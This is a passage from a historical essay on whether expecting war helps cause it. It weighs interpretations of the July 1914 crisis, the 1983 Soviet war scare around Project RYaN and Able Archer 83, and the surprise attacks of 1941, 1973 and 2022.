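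The first puzzle is weaker evidence than the second, since a government might restrain its ally simply because it wants peace. Moltke's reaction to the Kaiser's halt in the west also supports Copeland. He complained that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well. But Moltke had wanted war for years, so his remark is poor evidence about Bethmann. A British ambassador recorded that a German official had admitted fearing only that Russia would give in, but the ambassador heard this from another diplomat.

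Fischer's supporters also cite a visitor who saw "beaming faces everywhere" at the Prussian War Ministry on 31 July. But the Russian military attaché in Paris had seen "unconcealed joy" among French staff officers the day before, and Moltke reportedly wept that night as he predicted a world war. Soldiers' moods in either capital do not show what their governments had decided. Bethmann's telegram at three in the morning is better evidence. It is hard to reconcile with the most extreme version of Fischer's thesis, but it is compatible with the milder ones because Bethmann gave up so quickly.

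### The forecast about Russia

Copeland argues that Germany's leaders wanted war because they shared Moltke's fear that Russia would be too strong for them by about 1917, when its new strategic railways would also be ready. In July 1914 Bethmann told his assistant, Kurt Riezler, that the future belonged to Russia, "which grows and grows". He later called the war preventive "in a certain sense", and said that the army's warnings that time was running out had weighed heavily.

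Most historians accept that this reasoning influenced German policy, although some, including Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, deny that it drove Bethmann's decisions. The reasoning is also compatible with a gamble, since a leader who expects to lose a war in 1917 will take bigger risks in 1914 even if he would rather have peace.

Scholars disagree about whether the forecast was reasonable. Schuker says Germany had no intelligence showing that a stronger Russia would attack. The German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, told Jagow at the time that the general staff had been predicting a Russian threat since Bismarck's day and that none had come. Two leading businessmen, Max Warburg and Albert Ballin, told the Kaiser that Germany was gaining strength every year and could safely wait. Germany was spending only about 3.5 per cent of its national income on its armed forces, so it could have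 armed faster. Jervis, introducing the debate, finds German fears of a rearmed Russia not unreasonable, but thinks better policies might have dealt with them.

Trachtenberg argues that French and Russian leaders thought in much the same way. Early in 1913 the British ambassador in Paris reported that many people in France considered war inevitable within two years and thought it might be better to have it soon. On 6 August 1914 the French president, Raymond Poincaré, wrote that the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation, because France would later face new German threats.

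Copeland replies that making the best of a war expected within days is different from starting a war to avoid decline. France and Russia were getting stronger and had good reason to wait until 1917. This seems right about the years before July, and Poincaré made his remark after the war had begun. But France had one reason to prefer an early war. In a quarrel over Serbia it could count on Russian help, which it might not have had in a quarrel of its own.

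Copeland's account is also more compatible with self-fulfilling expectations than his emphasis on German choice suggests. He says Germans had talked publicly about preventive war for more than a year, and that this helped to convince the French and Russians that war was coming. France tightened its alliance with Russia and lent it money for railways, which then worried German planners.

### Shared risk-taking

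The historian Christopher Clark spread responsibility more widely in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). In his account, governments that barely understood or trusted each other took risks in quick succession. He emphasizes the Russian measures of 24 and 25 July, which he thinks made a general war much more likely. General Dobrorolsky, who ran the Russian army's mobilization section, later wrote that after 24 July the war was "already a decided thing". Clark and others also stress that France gave Russia something close to a blank cheque of its own.

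Trachtenberg's 2017 article supports much of this. He thinks German leaders wanted a local war and Russian leaders wanted a settlement that protected Serbia. In his view, each side preferred peace to a general war but would risk one to get its way. Such a contest can end in a general war even if both sides would rather avoid it, because each waits for the other to give in.

Schuker replies that Clark brings no new evidence about German policy and describes German leaders too kindly. He also thinks that although many governments took risks, those risks weren't equal. Russia was responding to an attack on a country it had resolved not to abandon again, while Germany had approved that attack in advance. But this is partly a judgment about blame. Germany's reason for continuing after it learned of Russia's preparations is more relevant to whether fear caused the war. It continued because it expected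 Russia to yield, a mistake that fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model.

### Would the war have come anyway?

The four readings keep different links in the chain from expectation to war:

| Reading | Was the expectation of war false at first? | Did preparations alarm the other side? | Did that alarm bring on the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and timetables | Yes | Yes | Yes |
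| Deliberate German choice | No, Sazonov was right about Germany | Yes | No, it gave Germany a pretext |
| Preventive calculation | Unknown, because the forecast concerned a later war | Yes, over several years | Yes, by making 1914 look like the last chance |
| Shared risk-taking | Partly, since each side hoped the other would yield | Yes | Yes, although leaders knew the danger |

To apply the counterfactual test, suppose that on 30 July the tsar had kept to his decision of the night before and waited another week. This is a small change, because he had already wavered. "The war" here means a general European war beginning in August 1914.

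Fischer thought Germany would have attacked anyway. But if Bethmann needed Russia to move first, to win over German socialists and keep Austria-Hungary committed, a tsar who delayed general mobilization would have made his task much harder. Russian fear may therefore have been necessary for war even if Germany wanted one. However, Moltke was already pressing for action before he heard of the general mobilization, because he knew of Russia's earlier measures. A week's delay might not have calmed him unless those measures had stopped too.

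Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that Germany had chosen war and that it was gambling. Suppose also that, without Russia's general mobilization, the chance of war in August was 90 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. The overall chance of war without the mobilization is then 65 per cent, which leaves a 35 per cent chance that the mobilization made the difference. For a historian who is 90 per cent sure that Germany had chosen war, that figure falls to 15 per cent. Most of the disagreement about the effect of the tsar's order is therefore disagreement about Bethmann's intentions.

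The answer is even less certain over a longer period. Another Balkan crisis would probably have occurred. But German leaders believed their chance of winning was disappearing, so a peace that lasted until 1917 might have removed their motive for attacking. They assumed without evidence that a stronger Russia would then start a war.

### How much weight 1914 can bear

The evidence best supports a mix of the gamble and the preventive calculation. German leaders took a large risk because they feared the future, and mutual alarm in the last week of July made it much harder to back out. If so, expecting war helped cause it, mainly through German leaders' long-held forecast about 1917 and less through panic about the next few days. Reiter's inclusion of 1914 as one of only three preemptive wars then looks doubtful.

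Theorists of the Cold War, worried about an accidental nuclear war, used 1914 differently. Schuker notes that Schelling's concern with the miscalculations of 1914 helped inspire the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. Researchers ran a simulation in which people played the leaders of 1914, and concluded that the war should not rationally have happened. Trachtenberg suspected that strategists kept the story of an inadvertent war because they wanted to believe it.

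The July crisis has influenced theories of war so much that it is also a poor test of them. Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, warn that testing a theory on a case that helped to shape it is a potentially serious problem. The spiral model and the cult of the offensive both owe a great deal to 1914, so it is unsurprising that they seem to fit it. The crisis of 1912–13 deserves more attention than it gets in these arguments. It involved many of the same governments, the same quarrel over Serbia and troops mobilized on the same border, but it ended without a general war.

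## The Soviet war scare of 1983

In the early 1980s Soviet intelligence officers searched Western capitals for signs that the United States was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The United States was not planning one. Unlike the fears of July 1914, the Soviet fear did not lead to war. But some historians think a NATO exercise in November 1983 nearly caused one, while others think Soviet leaders hardly noticed the exercise.

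### Why Soviet leaders were afraid

The generals who ran the Soviet armed forces had lived through the German invasion of 1941, which caught the country unprepared. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) writes that this memory haunted a generation of Soviet policymakers. Miles is a leading critic of the view that the world came close to nuclear war in 1983, but he accepts that Soviet leaders took surprise attack seriously as a long-term danger.

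NATO's plan to start deploying new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983 made the danger look more immediate to Moscow. The fullest American account of Soviet fears is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. New radars and satellites had given Moscow about 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from the United States, and by Soviet calculations a Pershing II would cut this to about 8. The official American figure for the missile's range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but sources in the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact put it at 2,500.

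Probably no more than three political leaders could authorize a Soviet nuclear launch, and if they acted a few minutes too late, the missiles would stay in their silos. One of the three was Yuri Andropov, who had led the country since November 1982 and was gravely ill by the autumn of 1983. Soviet bombers needed hours or days to get ready, and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were normally at sea. In Schelling's game, a government that would suffer this much from being struck first has reason to attack even when it thinks an enemy attack fairly unlikely.

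President Ronald Reagan's other weapons programmes seemed to fit the same pattern. The planned MX and Trident D-5 missiles would be accurate enough to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles. Warsaw Pact leaders imagined the new missiles destroying most of their weapons and the shield stopping the rest. Andropov granted that the shield might appeal to a layman, but he called it part of an American effort to gain the ability to strike first.

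The United States also deliberately frightened the Soviet Union. American warships sailed close to Soviet waters and launched aircraft that flew towards the border and turned back at the last minute. These operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did", in the words of an American government history quoted by the National Security Archive (2018), a private research group that publishes declassified documents. In the spring of 1983 navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on a Pacific island. Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any further intruders. On 1 September a Soviet fighter destroyed a Korean airliner that had strayed off course with 269 people on board. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, said privately that the Soviets had taken it for a spy plane.

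### Project RYaN

Before he became the Soviet leader, Andropov ran the KGB, the country's security and intelligence service. In the spring of 1981 he told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", including preparations for a nuclear strike. This became the task of RYaN, a KGB-led project to detect signs of a Western first strike. Its name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

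It is unclear how strongly Andropov himself expected an American attack. In July 1981 he told the East German security minister, Erich Mielke, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought it wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting, but added, "Maybe I am wrong." Miles cites this conversation to show that Andropov believed American leaders understood the risks. The National Security Archive cites his last remark to show that he thought an attack at least possible. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he had served who thought an attack could come at any moment.

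In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations in NATO countries a standing order on RYaN. Headquarters warned that an attack might come under cover of military exercises, and that only seven to ten days might pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing, which the KGB had never required before. They were to find out where Western leaders would shelter in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing.

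A catalogue of indicators from 1984 was more detailed. Officers were to look for unusually full car parks, changes in secretaries' arrival times, officials abruptly leaving dinners and balls, closed museums, and the mass slaughter of livestock. A government about to start a nuclear war might well do some of these things. But car parks also fill up for ordinary reasons, such as budget meetings, and few of the officers counting cars could have known how many were normally there.

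### The computer model

The KGB also tried to calculate the danger with a computer model. According to the Board, it developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The model contained about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data, including secret figures on the Soviet budget, labour force and currency reserves. The Politburo, the committee of top party leaders, reportedly received monthly results.

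The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it:

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model calculated by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. Just after a redacted passage, the report mentions a Soviet preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but it is unclear whose claim this was. The Board found that the model apparently had no link to military plans, and the Board had no evidence that the Politburo had prepared to act on the score. A score below 40 would therefore have led to a warning, but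 probably not to an attack.

The score measured strength and did not directly measure American intentions. It served as a forecast of war only because the KGB assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. If that assumption was wrong, better data could not have corrected the forecast. A series of bad harvests would have lowered the score and made an American attack look more likely, even if nothing had changed in Washington.

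There was already evidence against the premise that the United States would attack if it got far enough ahead. In the early 1950s it was far ahead in nuclear weapons and some of its officials urged a preventive war, but it did not attack. It also did not attack as the Soviet Union grew weaker after 1983 and collapsed in 1991.

The Board suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the model because almost all of them had trained as engineers. East German intelligence officers were more skeptical, noting how often earlier attempts to use computers in their work had failed. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, later called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

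### A loop of worry

The Board thought RYaN had created "a self-reinforcing cycle". Worried leaders ordered officers abroad to look for signs of attack, the officers sent whatever they could find, and their reports made the leaders more worried. None of the London officers working on RYaN believed an attack was imminent, but they reported alarming news because headquarters kept asking for it.

In March 1984, for example, the KGB station in London found a British newspaper story about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. It sent the story to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance", a format it had not used for more than three years. It also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters praised as especially interesting. Moscow often received such items without a source or explanation, so it could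 easily mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence.

Reports like these could mislead even a careful analyst. Suppose an analyst in Moscow puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, and assumes that each alarming report is one and a half times as likely when NATO is preparing to attack as when it is not. Ten such reports, sent fortnightly over about five months, would raise the estimate to about 37 per cent. But if the officers would have found something alarming to send every fortnight whether or not NATO was preparing to attack, the reports are not evidence of an attack, and the estimate should stay at 1 per cent.

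The RYaN feedback loop could run almost entirely inside the Soviet government, unlike a spiral between two states, with only a blood drive and some newspaper stories as input from Britain.

The evidence shows that headquarters demanded alarming reports and that officers supplied them. The evidence that these reports frightened Andropov or the Politburo is much weaker, and praise from headquarters does not show that they did. The best examples also date from four months after the NATO exercise, although two London officers had already complained in 1983 that their station's alarmist reporting might be misleading Moscow.

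The loop also weakened without any agreement between the two sides. By mid-1984 KGB officers sensed that the orders were becoming a ritual, and the attack that leaders had expected for more than two years had not come. When a senior KGB officer from London tried to discuss RYaN in Moscow in January 1985, a friend at headquarters answered with "a strong Russian expletive".

### Able Archer 83

NATO rehearsed a war in Europe every autumn in a series of exercises called Autumn Forge. The last part, Able Archer, was for headquarters staff, who practised requesting, approving and passing on orders to use nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November. In that year's script, Soviet armies invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway and then attacked West Germany with chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe, and when these failed to stop the advance, it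 launched an all-out attack.

Soviet intelligence had watched earlier Able Archers, but several things were different in 1983:

- NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, according to a British intelligence report quoted by the National Security Archive (2025).
- Earlier exercises had started with forces at General Alert, the highest stage. In 1983, messages sent beforehand moved them there on paper, stage by stage, from normal readiness.
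- Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.
- Earlier in Autumn Forge, 170 flights had carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.
- Staff several times referred to flights by B-52 bombers as "strikes", as Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, point out.

American officials knew that Soviet leaders were nervous. Reagan, Vice President George Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff took no part in NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise, because the White House wanted to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

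The Board judged the scale of the Soviet reaction unparalleled. From 4 to 10 November Soviet air units suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Some units stayed on 30-minute readiness around the clock, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Soviet aircraft also flew over 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during previous Able Archer exercises.

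Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, had to interpret this activity. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked him whether to raise the readiness of their own forces. Perroots replied that the Soviets were probably reacting to the exercise and that the Americans should watch carefully, but that the evidence did not justify a real alert. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), American commanders would ordinarily have responded by raising their own readiness, if only to show that they were watching.

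When Perroots made this choice, nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. The Board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". American analysts learned the full extent of the Soviet alert only two weeks after the exercise had ended. They had at first seen nothing odd in the grounded aircraft, because 7 November was a Soviet holiday, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. No spiral began, because the Americans noticed only some of the Soviet preparations at the time, and those did not frighten them.

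Perroots later became much more worried. In January 1989, shortly before he retired, he sent senior officials a memo asking what might have happened if the United States had begun a precautionary alert of its own. He called it "a potentially disastrous situation". His memo led the Board to begin its investigation.

### Propaganda or fear?

In May 1984 American intelligence agencies produced their first joint estimate of the war scare. They strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They thought Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda, meant to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements abroad. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later said that the Soviets were "just rattling their pots and pans". The agencies argued that Moscow had raised the readiness of only some air units, which showed that it did not expect NATO to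 attack.

The argument about the limited alert is a good one, because a government that expected a nuclear attack within days would probably have dispersed its bombers and sent more submarines to sea. But the Board found weaknesses in the estimate. Analysts had assumed that units they knew nothing about were not on alert. They had never seen the whole Soviet force go on alert, so they could not be sure what that would look like. A frightened government might also prepare quietly to avoid provoking the attack it feared. This last objection is hard to test, since either a calm or a frightened government might order a small alert.

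William Casey, the CIA director, was less sure than his analysts. In a June 1984 memo to Reagan, he distinguished threats that were easy to make from steps that demanded sacrifices. The Soviet Union had stopped lending army trucks for the harvest, switched tractor factories to making tanks and kept soldiers in service longer. Casey thought these sacrifices made the Soviets' stated concern more believable, much as gestures that require sacrifice are more convincing in Kydd's model. Reagan called the events "really scary". However, a country that expected years of harsh rivalry might have taken the same steps without fearing an imminent attack.

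The scare could also have been both genuine and exaggerated. Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, a senior Kremlin adviser, later admitted that "we scared our own people". Leaders who wanted to turn Western Europeans against the Pershing II missile had good reason to exaggerate a danger that some of them believed in.

In 1990 the Board concluded that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, but that the depth of their concern was "difficult to gauge". It criticized the 1984 analysts for giving one confident answer instead of weighing several possibilities. It also thought the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Jones and colleagues, whose organization spent 12 years getting the report released, regard it as the strongest evidence that the danger was real. The report drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, but the interviews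 were with American and British officials. It had much better evidence of what Soviet aircraft had done than of what Soviet leaders had thought.

### Gordievsky's telegram

Most of what the West knew about Soviet thinking came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence and defected in 1985. He said that on 8 or 9 November 1983 his station received an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases. He concluded that Moscow feared the exercise might be the start of a countdown to nuclear war.

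Nobody has found the telegram in an archive, and KGB officers who were then in Washington did not remember one like it. The KGB documents that Gordievsky smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed but do not connect it to Able Archer. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff in 1983, called Gordievsky's claims "self-serving falsifications". The historian Mark Kramer's gentler explanation, which Miles finds convincing, is that KGB officers passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and Gordievsky misinterpreted them.

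Documents support Gordievsky's account of RYaN. The texts of Andropov's 1981 speeches, which the National Security Archive published from Ukrainian KGB files, largely match what he had said. He never claimed that everyone in the KGB was afraid, and he later said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously. He is therefore a fairly good witness to what KGB headquarters asked of its officers, but he was not in a position to know what the General Staff or the Politburo thought during the exercise.

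Many books repeat the claim that war nearly broke out in 1983. An ISSF review of Miles's article mentions a thirty-three-line footnote listing works that accept it. According to Miles, most of these works rely directly or indirectly on Gordievsky's memory, so they add little to his testimony.

### The evidence from the East

Miles found no sign in the archives of the former Warsaw Pact countries that their leaders expected an attack or considered a preemptive strike. Kramer, Gordon Barrass and Vojtech Mastny had already reached similar conclusions, partly from Eastern sources.

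RYaN also looks much less threatening in these archives. In October 1983, barely a month before Able Archer, Kryuchkov told Wolf that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". A KGB research institute handled the work, rather than an operational department. Intelligence officials were still arguing about which indicators to use, and didn't settle on the final list of 292 until 1986. Miles concludes that nobody would have trusted RYaN as grounds for a nuclear strike.

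This seems right about the computer system for analysing indicators, but it is harder to reconcile with the Board's account of a model that had been running since 1979. They may have been separate projects, with the model comparing national strength and the system looking for signs of an attack. Either way, KGB stations were already collecting reports in 1983, so worrying news could still have reached Moscow while the computer system was unfinished.

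Warsaw Pact officials also knew a great deal about Able Archer. An East German military briefing explained that NATO was rehearsing nuclear war to meet the aims of the exercise, and that this did not reflect its view of the world situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. The Czechoslovak military's account of Able Archer was barely more than a page long. Soviet officers listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to launch.

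Some of this evidence cannot show how anyone reacted in November, because it came too early. The East German defence minister briefed his country's leader in September, and the military briefing described an exercise still to come. The Soviet Union might also not have shared its fears with its allies. According to the Board, a secret 1981 agreement had given Moscow the right to send Warsaw Pact forces to war without first consulting its allies.

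The Politburo's behaviour is better evidence, and it suggests that its members had not feared a nuclear attack during Able Archer. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner. But when it met on 15 November, four days after Able Archer ended, it discussed only domestic business. On 24 November it decided that Soviet forces should not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed into their airspace.

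The National Security Archive replies that Andropov was making the important decisions from his hospital bed, not in formal meetings. Miles answers that, according to Andropov's bodyguards, nobody made an emergency visit. Many of the people who would have known about a war scare have also denied that there was one. Mikhail Gorbachev, who was close to Andropov and sat on the Politburo, said that the matter never reached him.

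Both sides quote General Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces. Miles quotes him as saying that commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and was not planning a strike. The National Security Archive quotes what he said next: "we couldn't fully eliminate the chance that a nuclear strike might have been delivered". Yesin also recalled that missile units went on combat alert and received updates every six or eight hours. He was confident that the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, was in his protected command post at the height of the exercise. But he thought 1983 was less tense than the Cuban missile crisis, when he had served in Cuba.

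Denials from other officers may mean less than they seem to, partly because Soviet officials generally knew Able Archer as part of Autumn Forge. Akhromeyev told an interviewer in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer, but he called Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises. An officer who did not recognize the name might still have been worried at the time, but Akhromeyev also said that he had felt no immediate threat of war, which suggests that he was not very worried.

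Eight days after Able Archer, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in the party newspaper *Pravda* that NATO exercises were becoming "increasingly difficult to distinguish from a real deployment". Because the article was public, it could have been propaganda. A confidential General Staff journal repeated the claim in February 1984, which is somewhat better evidence of real concern, but military writers had good reason to quote their minister whether or not they agreed with him.

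### Near-war, one-sided alert or ordinary caution

Three readings of Able Archer remain possible:

| Reading | Best evidence for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Near-war: Soviet leaders came close to striking first | The nuclear side of the alert, and Gordievsky's telegram | No known document or Soviet witness shows leaders considering a strike |
| One-sided alert: some commanders prepared in case the exercise hid an attack | Yesin's account, Ustinov's warnings and the unusual scale of the reaction | Much of the evidence comes from Western intelligence and later interviews |
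| Ordinary caution: Soviet forces responded as they would to any large exercise | The calm reports from Soviet allies, and the Politburo's agenda | It does not easily explain why helicopters were moving nuclear weapons |

The evidence best supports a one-sided alert. Even the National Security Archive, which argues that the danger was real, says there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. But the calm reports from Eastern Europe do not show that every Soviet commander was calm. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* recounts that Robert Gates, a senior CIA official in 1983, later said he did not think "the Soviets were crying wolf", although he allowed that they may not have believed an attack was imminent.

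The length of the alert matters to all three interpretations. Miles says it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear weapons. If so, Soviet commanders relaxed when a disguised attack would have been most likely. The Board found that the alert was evidently over by 11 November and that the suspension of flights lasted until the 10th. If those dates are right, Soviet forces stayed ready through most of the exercise.

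Sources also disagree about whether the Soviets loaded nuclear bombs on planes in Eastern Europe. Slate reports that they did. In his 1989 memo, Perroots wrote that one air army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, replies that this does not prove anyone loaded live weapons. He thinks some readers have made too much of a passage about aircraft carrying jamming equipment. He also argues that Perroots changed his mind because he learned of Gordievsky's telegram, not because he had new facts about Soviet forces.

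A one-sided alert could still have been dangerous, depending on how the United States responded. In a 1989 reply to Perroots, two senior CIA officials accepted that another officer in his position might have recommended an American alert, with "serious escalatory consequences". Suppose there was a one in four chance of an American alert, and a one in fifty chance that it would have led to nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war would then have been one in 200, which is too low to call the episode a near-war but alarmingly high for a training exercise.

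In 1983 the Soviets prepared for an attack that was not coming, and no war followed. This false alarm does not fit any of the four kinds of forecast set out at the start, but it could have become a self-fulfilling prophecy if the other side had seen the preparations as a threat.

### What closed archives could settle

The KGB's archives, which have never been generally open to historians, could show whether Gordievsky's telegram existed, who received it and what it said. They might also contain the computer model's monthly scores and show whether anyone on the Politburo read them. The General Staff's orders could show when the alert began and ended, which units had live nuclear weapons, and whether commanders gave the exercise or the November holiday as the reason for it.

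Some of the missing evidence is in the West. Censors have removed most of the intercepted communications from the 1990 report, and Britain's own assessment of the Soviet reaction is still largely secret. Barrass, who served on the committee that prepared a British report on the exercise, says the report expressed even less alarm than the American analysts did.

In February 2021 the State Department published Perroots's memo and the CIA's reply in its official series on the history of American foreign relations. The National Security Archive reported in November 2025, citing the *Washington Post*, that the department had since deleted the 15 pages with these records. It was the first known case of the department removing declassified documents already published in the series. The department pointed to a 2024 appeals court ruling that let the CIA withhold the original memo, but the ruling did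 not address removing the published text. The National Security Archive has posted copies, so historians can still read Perroots's warning.

No archive can show for certain what Soviet commanders would have done if Perroots had recommended an alert. The best evidence would be their standing orders for a sudden rise in NATO's readiness, if those orders survive.

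## False alarms and missed attacks

The Soviet alert of 1983 was a false alarm. Other governments have made the opposite mistake, ignoring or playing down good evidence of an attack, partly because they were afraid of overreacting. A state that tries to keep its expectation of war from causing one also risks missing a real attack.

### The Soviet Union in 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Stalin had received 87 separate, credible warnings, by one count cited in *What Stalin Knew* (Steury 2006), a review of a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy. Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not turn east until he had dealt with Britain. Murphy found two letters in which Hitler assured Stalin that German troops were in eastern Europe only to keep them away from British bombers and to hide preparations for invading Britain. Some historians may doubt that the letters are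 genuine.

Stalin also feared that his own preparations would provoke Germany. He let German aircraft photograph Soviet territory and let German troops cross the border to gather intelligence. The order for his army to get ready went out only in the early hours of 22 June, and the Germans attacked many units before it reached them. They destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground and surrounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

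This caution might have worked if Germany had been the frightened rival that the spiral model describes, but its commanders were not expecting a Soviet attack. "After all, we cannot expect them to do us the favor of attacking," wrote Franz Halder, the chief of the German army's general staff. In 1942 Hitler said that he would have invaded even if he had known how many tanks the Soviet Union had. He may have been boasting, but the remark suggests that earlier Soviet preparations, which would have saved many soldiers and aircraft, would neither have provoked nor deterred him.

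A former Soviet officer who writes as Viktor Suvorov argues that Stalin was about to attack Germany, which would make the German invasion preemptive. Few historians think the Red Army was ready for such an offensive.

The warnings were also less clear at the time than they look now. Kirill Anderson points out in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion* that they gave different dates and that Soviet agencies sometimes contradicted each other. Churchill and Roosevelt sent warnings too, but Stalin had no particular reason to trust them. He did expect a war with Germany eventually. Hill writes in *Offense, Defence or the Worst of Both Worlds?* that the Soviet Union was strategically prepared for one but had deployed its forces badly.

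### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May to recover Sinai, which it had lost in 1967. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a costly alert. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, doubted that Egypt would attack, and when it did not, he seemed to have been right.

That autumn Egypt and Syria massed forces of unprecedented size along the front lines. Zeira's analysts interpreted the buildup as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. They assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), blamed much of the failure on these assumptions, which Israelis called "the conception".

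On 5 October the official estimate still gave war a "low probability", although five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely. The ministers and generals who read the estimate did not know that these analysts disagreed with it. At about 4.30 the next morning Zeira reported that the attack would come at 18.00. It came at about 14.00, before Israel could call up its reserves in an orderly way.

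*Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (2011) likewise finds that Israel had ample and accurate information about enemy movements but misjudged their purpose. Historians still argue about who was responsible. The Commission recommended removing Zeira and Elazar but found no such fault with Dayan or the prime minister, Golda Meir. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Oren, 2022) cites memoirs and declassified documents as it reconsiders how much blame the politicians deserve.

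The Commission's criticism of the army is more useful for other cases. Zeira had promised that he could always give enough warning to call up the reserves. The army believed him, so it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular troops alone. In the Commission's view, Elazar did not need to believe war was likely in order to prepare for it. It thought he should have recommended a partial call-up early that week, and a large one by the morning of 5 October, even if Egyptian and Syrian intentions were still unclear.

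### Ukraine in 2021–22

By late October 2021, American officials thought Russia might well invade Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes how President Biden shared the intelligence with allies and then began to publish it. On 3 December, officials gave *The Washington Post* a declassified document that showed Russia planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In February, they revealed a Russian plan to film a fake massacre as an excuse for invading.

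Some allied officials feared that a strong NATO response would provoke the attack the Americans were predicting. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also worried that full mobilization might let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a fight. In January, he and his advisers told the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, that the predictions might start a war. "We don't need this panic," Zelensky told reporters on 28 January, in a press conference broadcast on CNN's *Connect the World* (2022). He said the Russian build-up was no worse than a year earlier. IWPR's *Calm Down and Breathe* reports that a Russian ambassador then cited Zelensky at the UN Security Council to dismiss the warnings as "baseless hysteria".

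The Americans correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, but they expected the invasion around 16 or 17 February, and it began on the 24th. Zelensky had called up reservists the day before, according to Arab News' *US intel predicted Russia’s invasion plans. Did it matter?*. The American senator Mark Warner said that mobilizing earlier might have allowed "a bit of a better fight", though he did not claim it would have stopped the invasion.

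Zelensky later defended his choice. He told Khurshudyan, in *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*, that a public warning in October would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month and left it so weak that Russia would have conquered it in three days. He also complained that his allies had sent warnings when he needed weapons. The $7 billion figure probably exaggerates the effect of a warning alone, because Ukraine lost roughly that much each month once the war had started. Stars and Stripes (2022) reports that many Ukrainians reacted angrily to his admission, and some said they would have made different choices if they had known what was coming.

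It is unclear whether Putin had decided to invade when the warnings began. William Burns, the CIA director, left Moscow in November believing that he had. But The Intercept (2022) reports that the CIA was still telling the government in January that Putin had not decided. If so, the warnings could in principle have made him more or less likely to attack. There is no good evidence that they made him attack, and Russia had about 50 battle groups in place before the first big disclosure. The warnings did not deter him either, though they gave allies time to plan and made it harder for Russia to invent an excuse.

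### What an alarm is worth

The attack came in all three of these cases, which makes ignoring a warning look foolish. A government has to judge each warning without knowing whether an attack will follow, and most alarms about rare events are false.

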